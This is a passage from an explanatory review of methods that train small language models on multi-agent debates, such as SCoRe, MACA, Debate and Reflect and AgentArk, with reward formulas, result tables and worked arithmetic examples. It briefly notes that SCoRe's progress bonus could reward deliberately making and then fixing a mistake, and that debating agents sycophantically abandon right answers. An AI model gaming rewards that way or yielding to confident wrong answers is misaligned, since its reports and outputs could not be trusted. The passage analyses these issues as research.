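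Training on more of the transcript isn't necessarily better, either. Zhou and colleagues used *MAGDi*'s graphs to train Mistral 7B and a smaller Qwen model on four of the tasks. They grouped correct responses by how they arose, such as first answers or corrections, and compared their wording using the student's representation of words. They kept only enough examples from each group to cover the variation. This removed nearly 40 percent of the training targets, and average accuracy stayed within half a point of *MAGDi*'s for both students.

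### The mismatch argument

The main argument against copying is that transcripts contain the teachers' mistakes rather than the student's, and strong teachers make few. GPT-4 solved 90.7 percent of the GSM8K problems, while the untrained student, Mistral 7B, solved 44.05 percent. So on at least 46 of every hundred problems, the student fails and GPT-4 succeeds, and there is no GPT-4 mistake to repair.

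The next premise of the argument is that the student makes different mistakes from the debaters. This is plausible for a small student with large teachers from another company. It is less plausible when the debaters are copies of the student, because their first-round errors are by definition errors the student makes. But training changes the student, so even these errors can stop matching the ones it makes.

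The contested premise is that learning to repair one kind of mistake doesn't teach a model to repair others. A student that has often read "25 percent off and 10 percent tax come to 15 percent off" followed by an objection could lower its training loss by learning to object to that line, or by learning something broader, such as checking what amount each percentage applies to.

If the premises hold, copying has two likely outcomes. The student may learn corrections that its own mistakes never trigger. Or, if the loss includes the debate turns that contain mistakes, the student may learn to write a teacher's mistake so that it can follow with the correction it has learned. In both cases, the training loss falls and the student's text increasingly resembles the transcripts.

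### What happened when a model copied corrections

The best evidence on training a model to copy debates comes from an experiment without debates. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer MATH problems, then told it there might be an error and had it try again, without saying whether the first answer was right. They then fine-tuned the model on such pairs of attempts in two ways.

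The method Kumar and colleagues call STaR keeps the pairs in which the model turned a wrong answer into a right one, trains the model on them, and repeats the process three times. Pair-SFT instead places a wrong response next to a separate right response to the same problem, as if one were a revision of the other, like putting A's 34 beside B's 33. Kumar and colleagues also tried both methods with added examples in which both attempts were right. Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on new attempts by the model.

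The table converts their published shares of all 500 test problems into the correction and spoiling rates. All values are percentages.

| Training | First-pass accuracy | After review | Correction rate | Spoiling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
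| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

As one would expect after training only on examples with wrong first answers, the STaR model changed more answers, both wrong and right. Adding right-to-right examples cut the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones from 35.4 to 4.1 percent, but its correction rate fell by more than half. With the same addition, the Pair-SFT model no longer corrected any wrong answers or spoiled any right ones. The models had learned how often to change an answer without learning much about which answers needed changing. Kumar and colleagues also compared the wording of the two attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits at all, which they call behaviour collapse.

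Kumar and colleagues tested the mismatch more directly by tracking how often a Pair-SFT model corrected wrong answers over the course of training. They compared a fixed set of wrong answers, which the model had written before training, with the wrong answers it was currently producing. The correction rate rose on the fixed answers, including those to problems outside the training set, but fell substantially on the current ones. This supports the contested premise, even though conditions were more favorable than in most debate distillation because the example mistakes came from the same model at an earlier stage. Mistakes by GPT-4 or Bard would presumably differ more from those of a small student, though Kumar and colleagues did not test that.

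An experiment on programming with Gemini 1.0 Pro gave a similar result. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini repaired from 47.3 to 59.8 percent, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6. When Gemini reviewed its own programs on another benchmark, HumanEval, Pair-SFT lowered its correction rate from about 17 to 10 percent, while SCoRe raised it to about 32. The other model's faulty programs came from the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues used for training, so part of the contrast may come from the difference in problems rather than from who wrote the errors.

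### Training on the student's own attempts

On-policy training, in which the student trains on text it has just written, removes the difference between the mistakes in the examples and those the student makes. Kumar and colleagues found that this wasn't enough to teach a model to correct itself. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward a correct second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. A model can get the full reward on its training problems by learning to answer correctly the first time and then changing nothing.

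SCoRe discourages this in two stages. In the first, it rewards right second attempts while penalising the model for changing how it writes first attempts, so the model has to earn the reward through revision. In the second, it rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

less a penalty for drifting from the original model. Spoiling a right answer earns 1 − α.

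Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. Two right answers then receive a reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one receives a larger reward of 1 + α. On its own, the formula therefore favors making a deliberate mistake and then correcting it. There is no sign that this happened on MATH, where first-pass accuracy was 60.0 percent with and without the bonus. After review, the model scored 64.4 percent with the bonus and 62.6 percent without it. Leaving out the first stage also reduced the gain from review, from 4.4 points to 2.2.

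SCoRe's headline result is a 15.6-point improvement in the effect of review on MATH accuracy, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Nearly all of the improvement comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Out of 500 problems, the untrained model corrected 23 wrong answers and made 79 right answers wrong, while the SCoRe model corrected 29 and made 7 wrong. Pair-SFT had already prevented most of these harmful changes. SCoRe's final accuracy was 10.2 points higher than Pair-SFT's, but its first answers were already 7.6 points more accurate. The programming results are better evidence that the model learned to correct itself, because the share of all problems it corrected on review nearly doubled, from 7.9 to 15.2 percent, while its first answers got no better.

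Those who favour distilling debates can reply that they could filter transcripts so that right answers appear alongside mistakes, mask the wrong turns, and train on the student's own attempts. The MATH results support filtering to stop a model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but not to help it find more errors. As the loss formula shows, masking means the student isn't directly trained to write the mistakes, but the mistakes left in its context are still the teacher's. Luo and colleagues select corrective traces, but still describe the gains from their supervised variants as inconsistent across datasets.

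After a first round of copying, Zhou and colleagues use the student's own errors to make new lessons. The student answers its training questions again, and for each one it misses, a frozen copy of the student writes a lesson from the wrong answer and a correct solution from the debate. If the student answered 34 and the correct answer is 33, the lesson could explain why 34 is wrong and then work through to 33. Training on these lessons, along with some drawn from solved questions, raised average accuracy in unaided answers, rather than in review, by 4.88 points for Mistral and 2.51 for Qwen. Because the student learns to write the whole lesson from the question alone, it may learn to bring up and reject a wrong answer that it was not about to give.

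*MAD-OPD* trains the student on its own responses instead of the text of the debate. Several teachers debate a problem, or the situation that the student has reached in a longer task. They then read the student's response and, at each point, give their probabilities for the next token. The student doesn't see the debate, but training moves its probabilities towards theirs, with more weight on the teachers that report more confidence. If the student had written "25 percent off and 10 percent tax come to", teachers that had just settled this calculation would presumably give "15 percent off" a low probability, and training would make the student less likely to write it.

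With teachers of 14 and 8 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, *MAD-OPD* scored 2.4 percent higher on tool use and 3.7 percent higher on programming than the same kind of training with the better single teacher. This is evidence that debate can improve supervision of a student's own attempts, but not that the student learned to correct itself. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses no separate teachers. It samples several answers to each question from the student and keeps the questions with both right and wrong answers. It then trains the student to solve these questions alone and to judge between its own conflicting answers.

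## Training a model toward the answer a debate settles on

Designers can also discard a debate's text and keep only its final answer, which is 33 in the shirt debate. The student writes its own attempts at the question, and training makes the attempts that reach 33 more likely. Because the student trains on its own attempts, its teachers' mistakes no longer have to resemble its own. The method also doesn't need an answer key, since the agents supply the label. But the student never reads an objection or a correction, and if the agents settle on 34, training makes that wrong answer more likely.

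### How Debate, Train, Evolve works

In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) first ran debates among small open-weight models using Du and colleagues' prompt and found that accuracy barely improved. Agents often gave up a right answer for another agent's confident wrong one. When two answers conflicted, agents tended to adopt the one with the longer explanation, even if its logic was weak.

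The replacement prompt, reflect-critique-refine, has three steps. An agent says why its own answer might be wrong, then criticises two other agents' solutions by naming a flaw or a step it can't verify. It then gives its final answer, which it may change only if it adds a reasoning step that nobody has used. Under this rule, B could not move from 33 to 34 in the shirt debate just because A and C agreed. The prompt in the paper's appendix is looser. It tells agents to look for errors in every solution and then defend their answer, correct it, or explain why they agree with someone else's, but it includes no instruction to give two critiques or add a new step.

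In an earlier version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues define the sycophancy rate as the share of agents that switch to another agent's wrong answer without adding new reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a set of GSM8K problems altered to test how robust a model's reasoning is, the new prompt cut the average rate from 0.28 to 0.13. Debate accuracy across eight models rose by an average of 3.7 points on GSM-Plus and 1.9 on GSM8K. But harmful switches remained common in some teams. When three copies of Llama 3B debated the 1,319 GSM8K test problems with the new prompt, agents went from wrong to right 317 times and from right to wrong 265 times. The debate scored 72.63 percent, compared with 72.55 percent for one copy alone.

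A debate ends when all the agents agree or it reaches a maximum number of rounds, and its consensus answer becomes the label. Srivastava and colleagues also extract a rationale from the transcript, keeping the steps that several agents wrote and any that introduce a new symbolic manipulation. They then train the student with GRPO and use it to replace its earlier version in the debate. They can then repeat the cycle.

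### Working through the reward

For each training question, the student writes eight responses, and each one earns

reward = 2.0 × match + 0.5 × format + 0.5 × exp(−length/120).

Here match is 1 if the answer equals the consensus and 0 otherwise, format is 1 if the response follows the required layout, and length is the number of tokens.

For example, a smaller group might contain four responses to the shirt question, all well formatted and 120 tokens long. Two answer 33, which is the consensus, and two answer 34. The length term gives each response 0.5 × exp(−1), or about 0.18. The two that match the consensus score 2 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 2.68, and the other two score 0.68. The mean is 1.68 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1 for the matching responses and −1 for the others.

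GRPO then adjusts the probability of each token in each response. Write A for the advantage and ρ for the token's new probability divided by its old one. Training increases

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A) − 0.02D,

where clip holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, and D is the logarithm of the token's new probability divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. If a token in one of the 33 responses had a probability of 0.50, the first term stops growing once that probability reaches 0.60. For a token in one of the 34 responses, it stops growing once the probability has fallen to 0.40. The second term discourages the student from drifting far from the reference model over many updates.

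Srivastava and colleagues store the extracted rationale with each question but don't use it to calculate the reward, which depends only on the consensus answer, the layout and the length. The student would receive the same training signal whether B made a brilliant objection or none at all, as long as the debate ended with the answer 33.

The length term also matters more than its weight suggests. Suppose all four responses match the consensus, but two take 60 tokens and two take 240. Their rewards are about 2.80 and 2.57. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as those separating an answer of 33 from one of 34. A response that first gives 34, then corrects it to 33 by applying the tax to the reduced price, will usually need more tokens than one that gives 33 directly, so it gets a lower reward. When such a response does get a positive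 advantage, that advantage applies to every token, including those in the mistake.

The appendix gives a different reward, which replaces the length term with 0.5 each for a numeric answer and for the right number of layout tags. With this reward, the four responses in the first example would still get advantages of +1 and −1, but the preference for short answers would disappear. It isn't clear which version produced the published results.

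### What the trained models gained

The table gives accuracy in percent for each model before training, for a debate among three agents, and for the single trained model.

| Model | GSM-Plus: before | Debate | After | GSM8K: before | Debate | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 42.00 | 53.33 | 55.92 | 62.77 | 72.33 | 73.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.75 | 68.00 | 69.50 | 84.08 | 85.14 | 86.05 |
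| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.62 | 74.17 | 74.71 | 90.67 | 91.21 | 88.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.79 | 77.25 | 78.88 | 92.80 | 93.33 | 93.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.67 | 51.12 | 53.79 | 72.55 | 73.84 | 75.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.62 | 60.79 | 66.17 | 81.73 | 82.18 | 86.81 |

All six models improved on GSM-Plus, by 8.92 points on average, and each ended slightly above the debate. On GSM8K, the average gain over the untrained models was 3.1 points. The 0.84 that the paper reports is the gain over the debate.

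Srivastava and colleagues trained each model for 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps at two sampling temperatures (a higher temperature makes a model's choice of tokens more random), and most of the scores in the table are the highest of these six runs. Two of the GSM-Plus scores, 69.50 for Qwen 3B and 78.88 for Qwen 14B, don't appear in the appendix's list of runs. If we replace them with the best listed scores for those models, the average gain on GSM-Plus is 8.4 points. If we instead use the longest training and the lower temperature for every model, the average gain is 7.2 points, so the improvement doesn't depend much on picking the best run.

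On GSM8K, however, the same setting left Llama 3B at 3.26 percent and Llama 8B at 0.15 percent, probably because the models stopped producing readable answers. Anyone using the method on questions without known answers would still need some labelled questions to tell good runs from failed ones.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost accuracy on GSM8K in all six runs, and the table shows the smallest of these losses. Srivastava and colleagues inspected its training traces and concluded that the traces overemphasised shortcuts, which hurt on easier questions. The length term, if it was in use, may also have contributed, because a model that already solves nine problems in ten will often match the consensus in all eight responses. Once those responses all follow the format too, their rewards can differ only by length.

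Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. Models trained on GSM8K gained an average of 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 1.7 on CommonSenseQA, but the smallest Qwen lost 2.2 points on CommonSenseQA and Llama 3B lost 1.1 on ARC-Challenge. The average gain on other benchmarks is 5.8 points in the paper's abstract, but in its table of transfer results it is 5.1 on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and 2.7 across all four tests.

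Repeating the cycle brought almost no improvement. The appendix lists second-round scores for four models on GSM8K and GSM-Plus, and none is higher than the corresponding first-round score. The smallest Qwen model fell from 55.92 percent to at most 50.12 percent on GSM-Plus. Srivastava and colleagues attribute such losses to drift from the earlier model, since high sampling temperatures increased both the drift and the loss. They therefore lowered the temperature in later rounds for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

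Training stalled even though debate still produced better answers than the single model. Three copies of the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen reached 77.75 percent on GSM-Plus in their best debate setting, about three points above one copy alone. The second round of training didn't transfer this advantage to the single model.

### Choosing a training objective

Srivastava and colleagues also compared GRPO with the two simpler methods on GSM-Plus, running all three for 10,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to copy the debate answers, and preference optimisation treated the majority answer as the preferred one. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from the untrained model.

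| Objective | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +5.3 | −3.4 | −0.7 |
| Preference optimisation | +9.3 | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| GRPO | +13.9 | +7.8 | +6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning left the two larger models worse than before training. According to the paper's text, preference optimisation also hurt the 3-billion-parameter model, but the table shows a gain of 2.6 points. GRPO scored highest for every model and moved the models less far from their starting point than preference optimisation did. Srivastava and colleagues attribute its success to this smaller shift. GRPO also rewards responses the student has just written, while the other two methods train on a fixed collection. The GRPO scores for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models are the best of six runs, and the paper describes no such search for the other two methods.

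### Learning from the agents that disagree

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the wrong answers from a debate as examples of what to avoid, whereas Srivastava and colleagues' reward doesn't use them. Its method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), runs a debate among three copies of a model with one round of revision, then divides the three final responses by whether they agree with the majority. If the shirt debate ends with two agents at 33 and one at 34, the two 33s become positive examples and the 34 a negative one. A unanimous debate gives nothing to contrast. In one analysis, about 70 percent of 742 problems gave a usable contrast.

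Samanta and colleagues compared four objectives for training on these groups. The first is supervised fine-tuning on the agreeing responses alone. GRPO has the student write new responses and rewards those whose answer matches the majority. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pairs each agreeing response y⁺ with each dissenting one y⁻ and reduces the loss

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]).

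Here p is the student's probability of writing the response, p₀ is that probability before training, β is 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If the student becomes twice as likely to write the 33 response and half as likely to write the 34 response, the bracket is 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.626. The fourth objective, KTO, also makes agreeing responses more likely and dissenting ones less likely, but it doesn't need them in pairs, which helps when one group is much larger.

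In training, the student's input includes the other agents' first answers. If a revision mentions another agent's objection, the student can therefore read that objection, which wasn't the case when *MAGDi* trained on correct responses from later rounds. But the student won't have those answers when it works alone. Samanta and colleagues tested DPO with and without them on four models and two tests. Including them raised individual agents' accuracy after reading the others' answers in seven of eight cases, but raised their accuracy before reading them in only five. For Llama 8B on MATH, including them lowered the accuracy of answers given alone from 49.87 to 46.40 percent, but raised the accuracy of answers revised after reading the others' from 51.47 to 57.80 percent.

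Each model trained on 1,500 questions per test. The table gives each model's accuracy when it answers alone, averaged over the maths tests MATH, GSM8K and MathQA.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 11.9 | 13.9 | 23.3 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3B | 36.4 | 35.1 | 39.2 | 49.7 | 50.2 |
| Phi 4B | 45.6 | 46.1 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 48.5 |
| Llama 8B | 36.8 | 32.0 | 41.7 | 50.1 | 58.2 |

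The single-model gain highlighted in the abstract, 21.51 points on MathQA, came from training Llama 8B with DPO. Results were uneven, however. DPO raised Phi's GSM8K score by 9.6 points but left its MATH score unchanged and lowered its MathQA score by one point.

Imitation worked worst in both papers, but the best method differed. In Samanta and colleagues' tests, the two methods that contrast agreeing and dissenting responses beat GRPO for every model except Phi. The difference may come from the amount of training, since Srivastava and colleagues ran GRPO for thousands of steps, while Samanta and colleagues made at most three passes over 1,500 questions. Neither result shows that one objective is generally better for learning from debates.

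Repeated rounds worked slightly better with MACA than with Debate, Train, Evolve. Across four models and two tests, MACA raised average accuracy on first answers from 37.3 percent to 51.0 after one round, 51.4 after two and 51.8 after three.

### Better reasoning or shorter answers

Samanta and colleagues limited every response to 256 tokens to save compute, and many untrained models reached the limit before giving an answer. In one example, two cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride toward each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. The untrained model correctly calculated that the gap closes at 30 miles per hour, but then wrote the total distance ridden as 45 + 30t instead of 30t. It set this total equal to 45, got a meeting time of zero hours, wrote that this made no sense, and started again, but ran out of tokens. After training, the model divided 45 by 30, multiplied by 18 and gave the right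 answer, 27 miles from the faster cyclist's starting point, with less self-criticism than the untrained model had shown.

Samanta and colleagues estimate that at least 69 percent of each gain came from better reasoning and the rest from finishing within the token limit. Their tests with a limit of 512 tokens suggest that finishing mattered more than that. For Llama 3B on GSM8K, they attribute only 0.2 of a 10.8-point gain to finishing. But doubling the limit raised the untrained model's score from 69.6 to 76.8 percent, and at that limit the trained model did no better, scoring 76.6.

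Other gains remained with the larger limit, where training still raised Qwen 2B from 47.4 to 72.0 percent on GSM8K. With 2,048 tokens, which let every response finish, its gain on MATH fell from 15.2 points to 6.2, while its gain on GSM8K fell only from 26.8 to 24.7. Trained models' responses were also 22 to 36 percent shorter when the limit allowed longer ones.

The improvement on unfamiliar tests also needs careful interpretation. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Qwen 2B rose from about 0.5 percent to 16.7 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so most of the failures before training, and many after it, must have been failures to give a readable answer. On CommonSenseQA, the same model gained 59.6 points, of which Samanta and colleagues attribute 38.2 to putting the answer in the required format.

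### When the agents agree on a wrong answer

Training a model toward the answer that debating agents agree on can reinforce a shared mistake. In one of Samanta and colleagues' debates, the agents had to work out when a couple should leave for an 8 p.m. flight if they must check in two hours early and need an hour to reach the desk. The correct answer is 5 p.m. at the latest. The agents first answered 7, 9 and 5, and then the agent that had said 7 switched to 9, so two of the three agreed on a wrong answer. The third agent kept its answer and explained that the others were adding the travel time instead of counting back from the check-in time.

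The majority answer is 9 p.m., an hour after the flight leaves. MACA would label the two wrong responses as preferred and the right one as dissenting. Training would then lower the probability of the only response that identifies the mistake. For someone who wants a self-critical model, this is worse than an ordinary labelling error, because that response contains the kind of criticism the model should learn.

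In Samanta and colleagues' analysis of 742 problems, majority responses were right 68.0 percent of the time and minority responses 28.1 percent. The labels therefore favored correct responses on average, but almost a third of the preferred responses were wrong. Srivastava and colleagues' labels were probably no better for weak models. Debates among copies of the smallest Qwen model got 53.33 percent of the GSM-Plus test questions right, and the untrained model did about equally well on the training and test questions. If the training debates were as accurate as the test debates, nearly half of the labels for that model were wrong. The student still scored 55.92 percent after training.

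This is partly because a wrong label does harm only if the student sometimes gives the same wrong answer. If a debate settles on 38.4 and none of the student's eight responses says 38.4, none of them earns the 2 points for matching, so the label doesn't affect which answer becomes more likely. Labels are dangerous when they repeat a mistake the student already tends to make, such as 34 for the shirt.

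If three agents answer independently, each is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is 0.65 when p is 0.6, but only 0.35 when p is 0.4. Training toward the majority answer would therefore tend to make a model more accurate if it is usually right and less accurate if it is usually wrong. If wrong answers vary widely, two agents rarely give the same one, so they seldom outvote a right answer. Debate can improve these odds when an agent with the right answer persuades the others, or worsen them when that agent yields.

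MACA makes models more consistent. The share of Qwen 2B's sampled GSM8K answers that agreed with its most common answer rose by 27.6 percentage points. Samanta and colleagues found that consistency and accuracy rose together, with correlations above 0.86, but they measured this over whole tests. On a question where the model's most common answer is wrong, greater consistency means more wrong answers, so average accuracy can rise while the model grows more confident in its most common misconceptions.

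Samanta and colleagues' main reply is that training on the true answers would have worked little better. They repeated the training with labels from the answer key. The table gives single-model accuracy on MATH and GSM8K, averaged over four models. The average before training is 37.3 percent.

| Objective | Labels from debate | Labels from the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.2 | 35.7 |
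| GRPO | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| KTO | 48.9 | 40.2 |
| DPO | 51.5 | 49.1 |

This is good evidence that wrong labels did little damage to average scores in these experiments, but weaker evidence that the consensus answer is as good a training target as the correct one. Most of the difference for KTO comes from Llama 3B, whose accuracy fell by more than half when it trained on correct labels, which suggests a failed training run. The token limit may also have hidden some of the harm from wrong labels. A response cut off by the limit has no answer to match, so it counts as dissenting when other agents agree on an answer and as wrong under the answer key. Both kinds of label therefore train the model to finish within the limit.

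Samanta and colleagues also defend debate labels against the alternatives. Sorting responses by the model's own confidence separated right from wrong less well than sorting them by majority, with 51.5 percent of high-confidence responses right and 33.2 percent of low-confidence ones. Training on debate labels also usually produced better single models than training on labels from one round of voting. They also report that training fixed some of the errors that had misled the original debates. One problem asked how far a car can go on a 12-gallon tank if it uses 4 gallons over 100 miles. Before training, two agents answered 48 and outvoted the third, which had the right answer of 300 miles. After training, all three answered 300.

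Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify existing biases, needs a model good enough to reach a useful consensus, and does not check intermediate steps. The last limitation applies even when the consensus is right. In the gift-bag problem, GPT-3.5 reached the correct answer, $24, after wrongly criticizing its own work. If a debate had settled on $24, both methods would have counted that response as good.

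## Training a model on criticism and revision

Training toward a consensus answer does not directly reward good criticism. Debate and Reflect, AgentArk and Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning try to include criticism in training. In Debate and Reflect, the student reads criticism before it answers. AgentArk's students copy the debaters' reasoning or learn from a model that scores their steps. In Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, the student criticizes its own conflicting answers. All three methods need training questions with known answers.

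### Criticism in the prompt

In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (Zhou, Huang and Liao, 2025), the student model, Mistral 7B, debates GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds. After each round, the agents' answers are compared with the answer key. Agents with wrong answers are shown the correct one and prompted to reflect on their mistake, and agents with right answers write feedback for them. The next round's prompt contains the responses, reflections and feedback.

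One MATH problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 128, 144 and 480, which is 16. The student listed the steps of the Euclidean algorithm but then wrote false factorisations, such as 128 = 4 × 32², and answered 36. Its prompt for the reflection included the correct answer, but the student still misidentified its error. It attributed the error to using prime factors, which it called unnecessary and risky with larger numbers, although they work here if the factorisations are right. A teacher's feedback was more accurate, noting that the student had never carried out the algorithm it listed and that 128 is 2⁷.

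Zhou, Huang and Liao turn these debates into preference trees, each with a root and two branches. The root is the prompt for one round. It contains the question and, after the first round, what the agents wrote in the round before. The branches are two responses to that prompt, one right and one wrong. Suppose that in the second round of the shirt debate A moves to 33 but C stays at 34. The root then holds the question, the first answers (34, 33 and 34), B's feedback and the reflections by A and C. A's new response is the preferred branch and C's is the rejected one. Because a small student can't train on very long prompts, material that doesn't fit goes into further trees. A thousand debates on MATH problems produced 7,744 trees.

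Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses from the debates, with only the question as input. The second trains on the trees with the same DPO loss as in Samanta and colleagues' experiments. The prompt is now the root of the tree, so it includes any reflections and feedback from the previous round. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities have moved since the end of the first stage.

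The training signal therefore applies only to the two responses, while the reflections and feedback are just text the student reads. The debate prompt also prohibited explicit mentions of other agents, so a preferred response will usually look like an ordinary solution. In the shirt example, the student becomes more likely to write "10 percent of 30 is 3" after reading B's objection, but it isn't trained to write the objection.

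In these trees, only wrong answers receive reflections and feedback, so criticism in the root is a reliable sign that an answer is wrong. A student could learn to avoid criticised answers and repeat uncriticised ones without checking any arithmetic, but it won't have that sign when it works alone.

### What the preference stage added

The table shows Mistral 7B's percentage accuracy on MATH and on three subjects from MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

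| Training | Computer science | Physics | Biology | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.49 | 18.46 | 48.95 | 8.02 | 23.98 |
| Claude 3.5's responses only | 30.73 | 30.77 | 62.76 | 16.56 | 35.21 |
| Debate and Reflect, first stage | 32.68 | 29.23 | 64.44 | 17.64 | 36.00 |
| Debate and Reflect, both stages | 33.17 | 34.77 | 67.36 | 17.32 | 38.16 |

The full method gains 14.18 points on average. The first stage, which contains no criticism, accounts for 12.02 of them, and the preference stage adds the other 2.16. The preference stage helped most in physics, where the model answered 18 more of the 325 test questions correctly. In computer science it answered one more correctly, and its MATH score fell slightly.

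Zhou, Huang and Liao suspected that Mistral was too weak to learn more about MATH, so they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same debates. Its MATH score rose from 45.78 to 47.06 percent after the first stage and to 48.02 after the second. The second stage also raised Llama's scores in all three MMLU Pro subjects by 1.5 to 2.4 points. The benefit of the second stage is therefore small but fairly consistent for a student that can already solve a good share of the problems. The form of the preference loss seems to matter little. A variant that also directly raises the probability of the preferred response averaged 38.14 with Mistral.

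Debate and Reflect also beat *MAGDi* by 11 points on average. That comparison deserves less weight because the reimplemented *MAGDi* scored only 27.15, well below training on any single teacher, whereas *MAGDi* had beaten every single-teacher baseline in its own experiments.

Zhou, Huang and Liao went further than most by having the trained student model review its physics answers. In one version, the student reflected on its answer and updated it. In the other, it acted as a teacher commenting on someone else's answer, then revised. They repeated both reviews with students trained on debates without reflections, feedback or both.

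| Training data | After self-reflection (%) | After playing the teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 36.92 | 37.54 |
| Without reflections | 33.85 | 32.62 |
| Without teacher feedback | 32.31 | 32.00 |
| Without either | 31.38 | 31.08 |

The complete student scored 34.77 percent before review. It answered seven more questions correctly after reflection and nine more after playing the teacher. According to the paper, the other students failed to correct themselves, but it gives no scores for them before review. If the student trained without any criticism started at 31 percent, review left its score unchanged, and if it started at 34, review lowered it. The gap of about five and a half points in the table could also come mostly from worse first answers. The paper also doesn't report how many right answers each review changed to wrong ones. A net gain of seven could mean eight corrections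 and one new error, or thirty corrections and twenty-three new errors.

The student never trained to write criticism, so it is a little surprising that review helped at all. But it did practise answering after criticism, and that may be enough if the reflections it writes resemble those it read in training. Asking the student to answer twice without reflection would have shown whether the reflection mattered.

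### Copying the reasoning of debaters

Luo and colleagues keep the student out of the debate. Five copies of one teacher model (Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 3 27B) debate for up to three rounds, and another agent summarises the final answer. Qwen2.5 72B then compares each agent's final answer with the known correct answer, without assessing the reasoning. The questions come from GSM8K, MATH, MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and MetaMathQA, a large collection of augmented maths problems. The full dataset has about 342,000 questions and two million traces.

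The published counts show exactly six traces per question for every dataset and teacher, which is what five agents and a summariser would produce before filtering. Removing wrong answers should leave fewer traces for hard questions than for easy ones, so the counts probably describe the unfiltered data. If so, they don't show how many correct traces the students trained on.

It's also unclear how many of the traces contain a correction. According to the main text, corrective traces get priority, but the appendix describes a filter for right answers and a selection for variety, with no step that checks whether an agent changed its answer. With a teacher as strong as Qwen3 32B, most correct traces on grade-school problems must have been right from the start.

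The simplest of AgentArk's three training methods is supervised fine-tuning on successful traces. The loss covers the reasoning and the final answer, including any mistakes corrected later in the trace.

The second kind uses up to three correct traces per question, and a model picks ones that solve the problem in different ways. For the shirt, one trace might take off the discount first, going from 40 to 30, and then add the tax to reach 33. Another might add the tax first, going from 40 to 44, and then take off a quarter to reach 33. The student trains on each trace with the same token-by-token loss. This teaches it several ways to reach the answer, and a model that knows two could use one to check the other. But the traces are chosen for variety, so they need not contain any criticism. Questions that fewer than two agents answer correctly are dropped, which removes many of the cases where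 one agent's objection might have corrected the others.

### Scoring each step against the group

AgentArk's third kind of training, process-aware distillation, comes closest to rewarding good criticism. It first trains a process reward model, which starts as a copy of the student with an added part that outputs a score. Training updates only the last layer and the scoring part at first, then the whole model.

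The scores come from comparisons between steps. For each preferred step, training samples competing steps from other agents' traces. If s⁺ is the preferred step's score, between 0 and 1, and each s⁻ is the score of a competing step, the loss for that step is

−log[exp(s⁺/τ) ÷ (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))],

where Σ adds up the competing steps and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. Suppose the preferred step is "10 percent of 30 is 3", the only competing step is "25 percent off and 10 percent tax come to 15 percent off", and τ is 0.1. If both steps have the same score, the loss is 0.69. If they score 0.6 and 0.4, it falls to 0.13.

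Luo and colleagues write that this objective favours steps "more consistent with the multi-agent debate consensus" and reflects relative correctness instead of absolute labels. So a high score means a step resembles what the group settled on. Checking the consensus against the answer key prevents the worst outcome, in which B yields and the scoring model learns to prefer the 15 percent step. It can't catch a bad step in a trace that ends correctly, like GPT-3.5's false criticism in the gift-bag problem. A correct but unusual step could also score low. If most agents take the discount first, the correct step "add 4 dollars of tax to get 44" comes from another agent's trace and might serve as a competing step. The scoring model might then discourage a route that training on varied traces would encourage.

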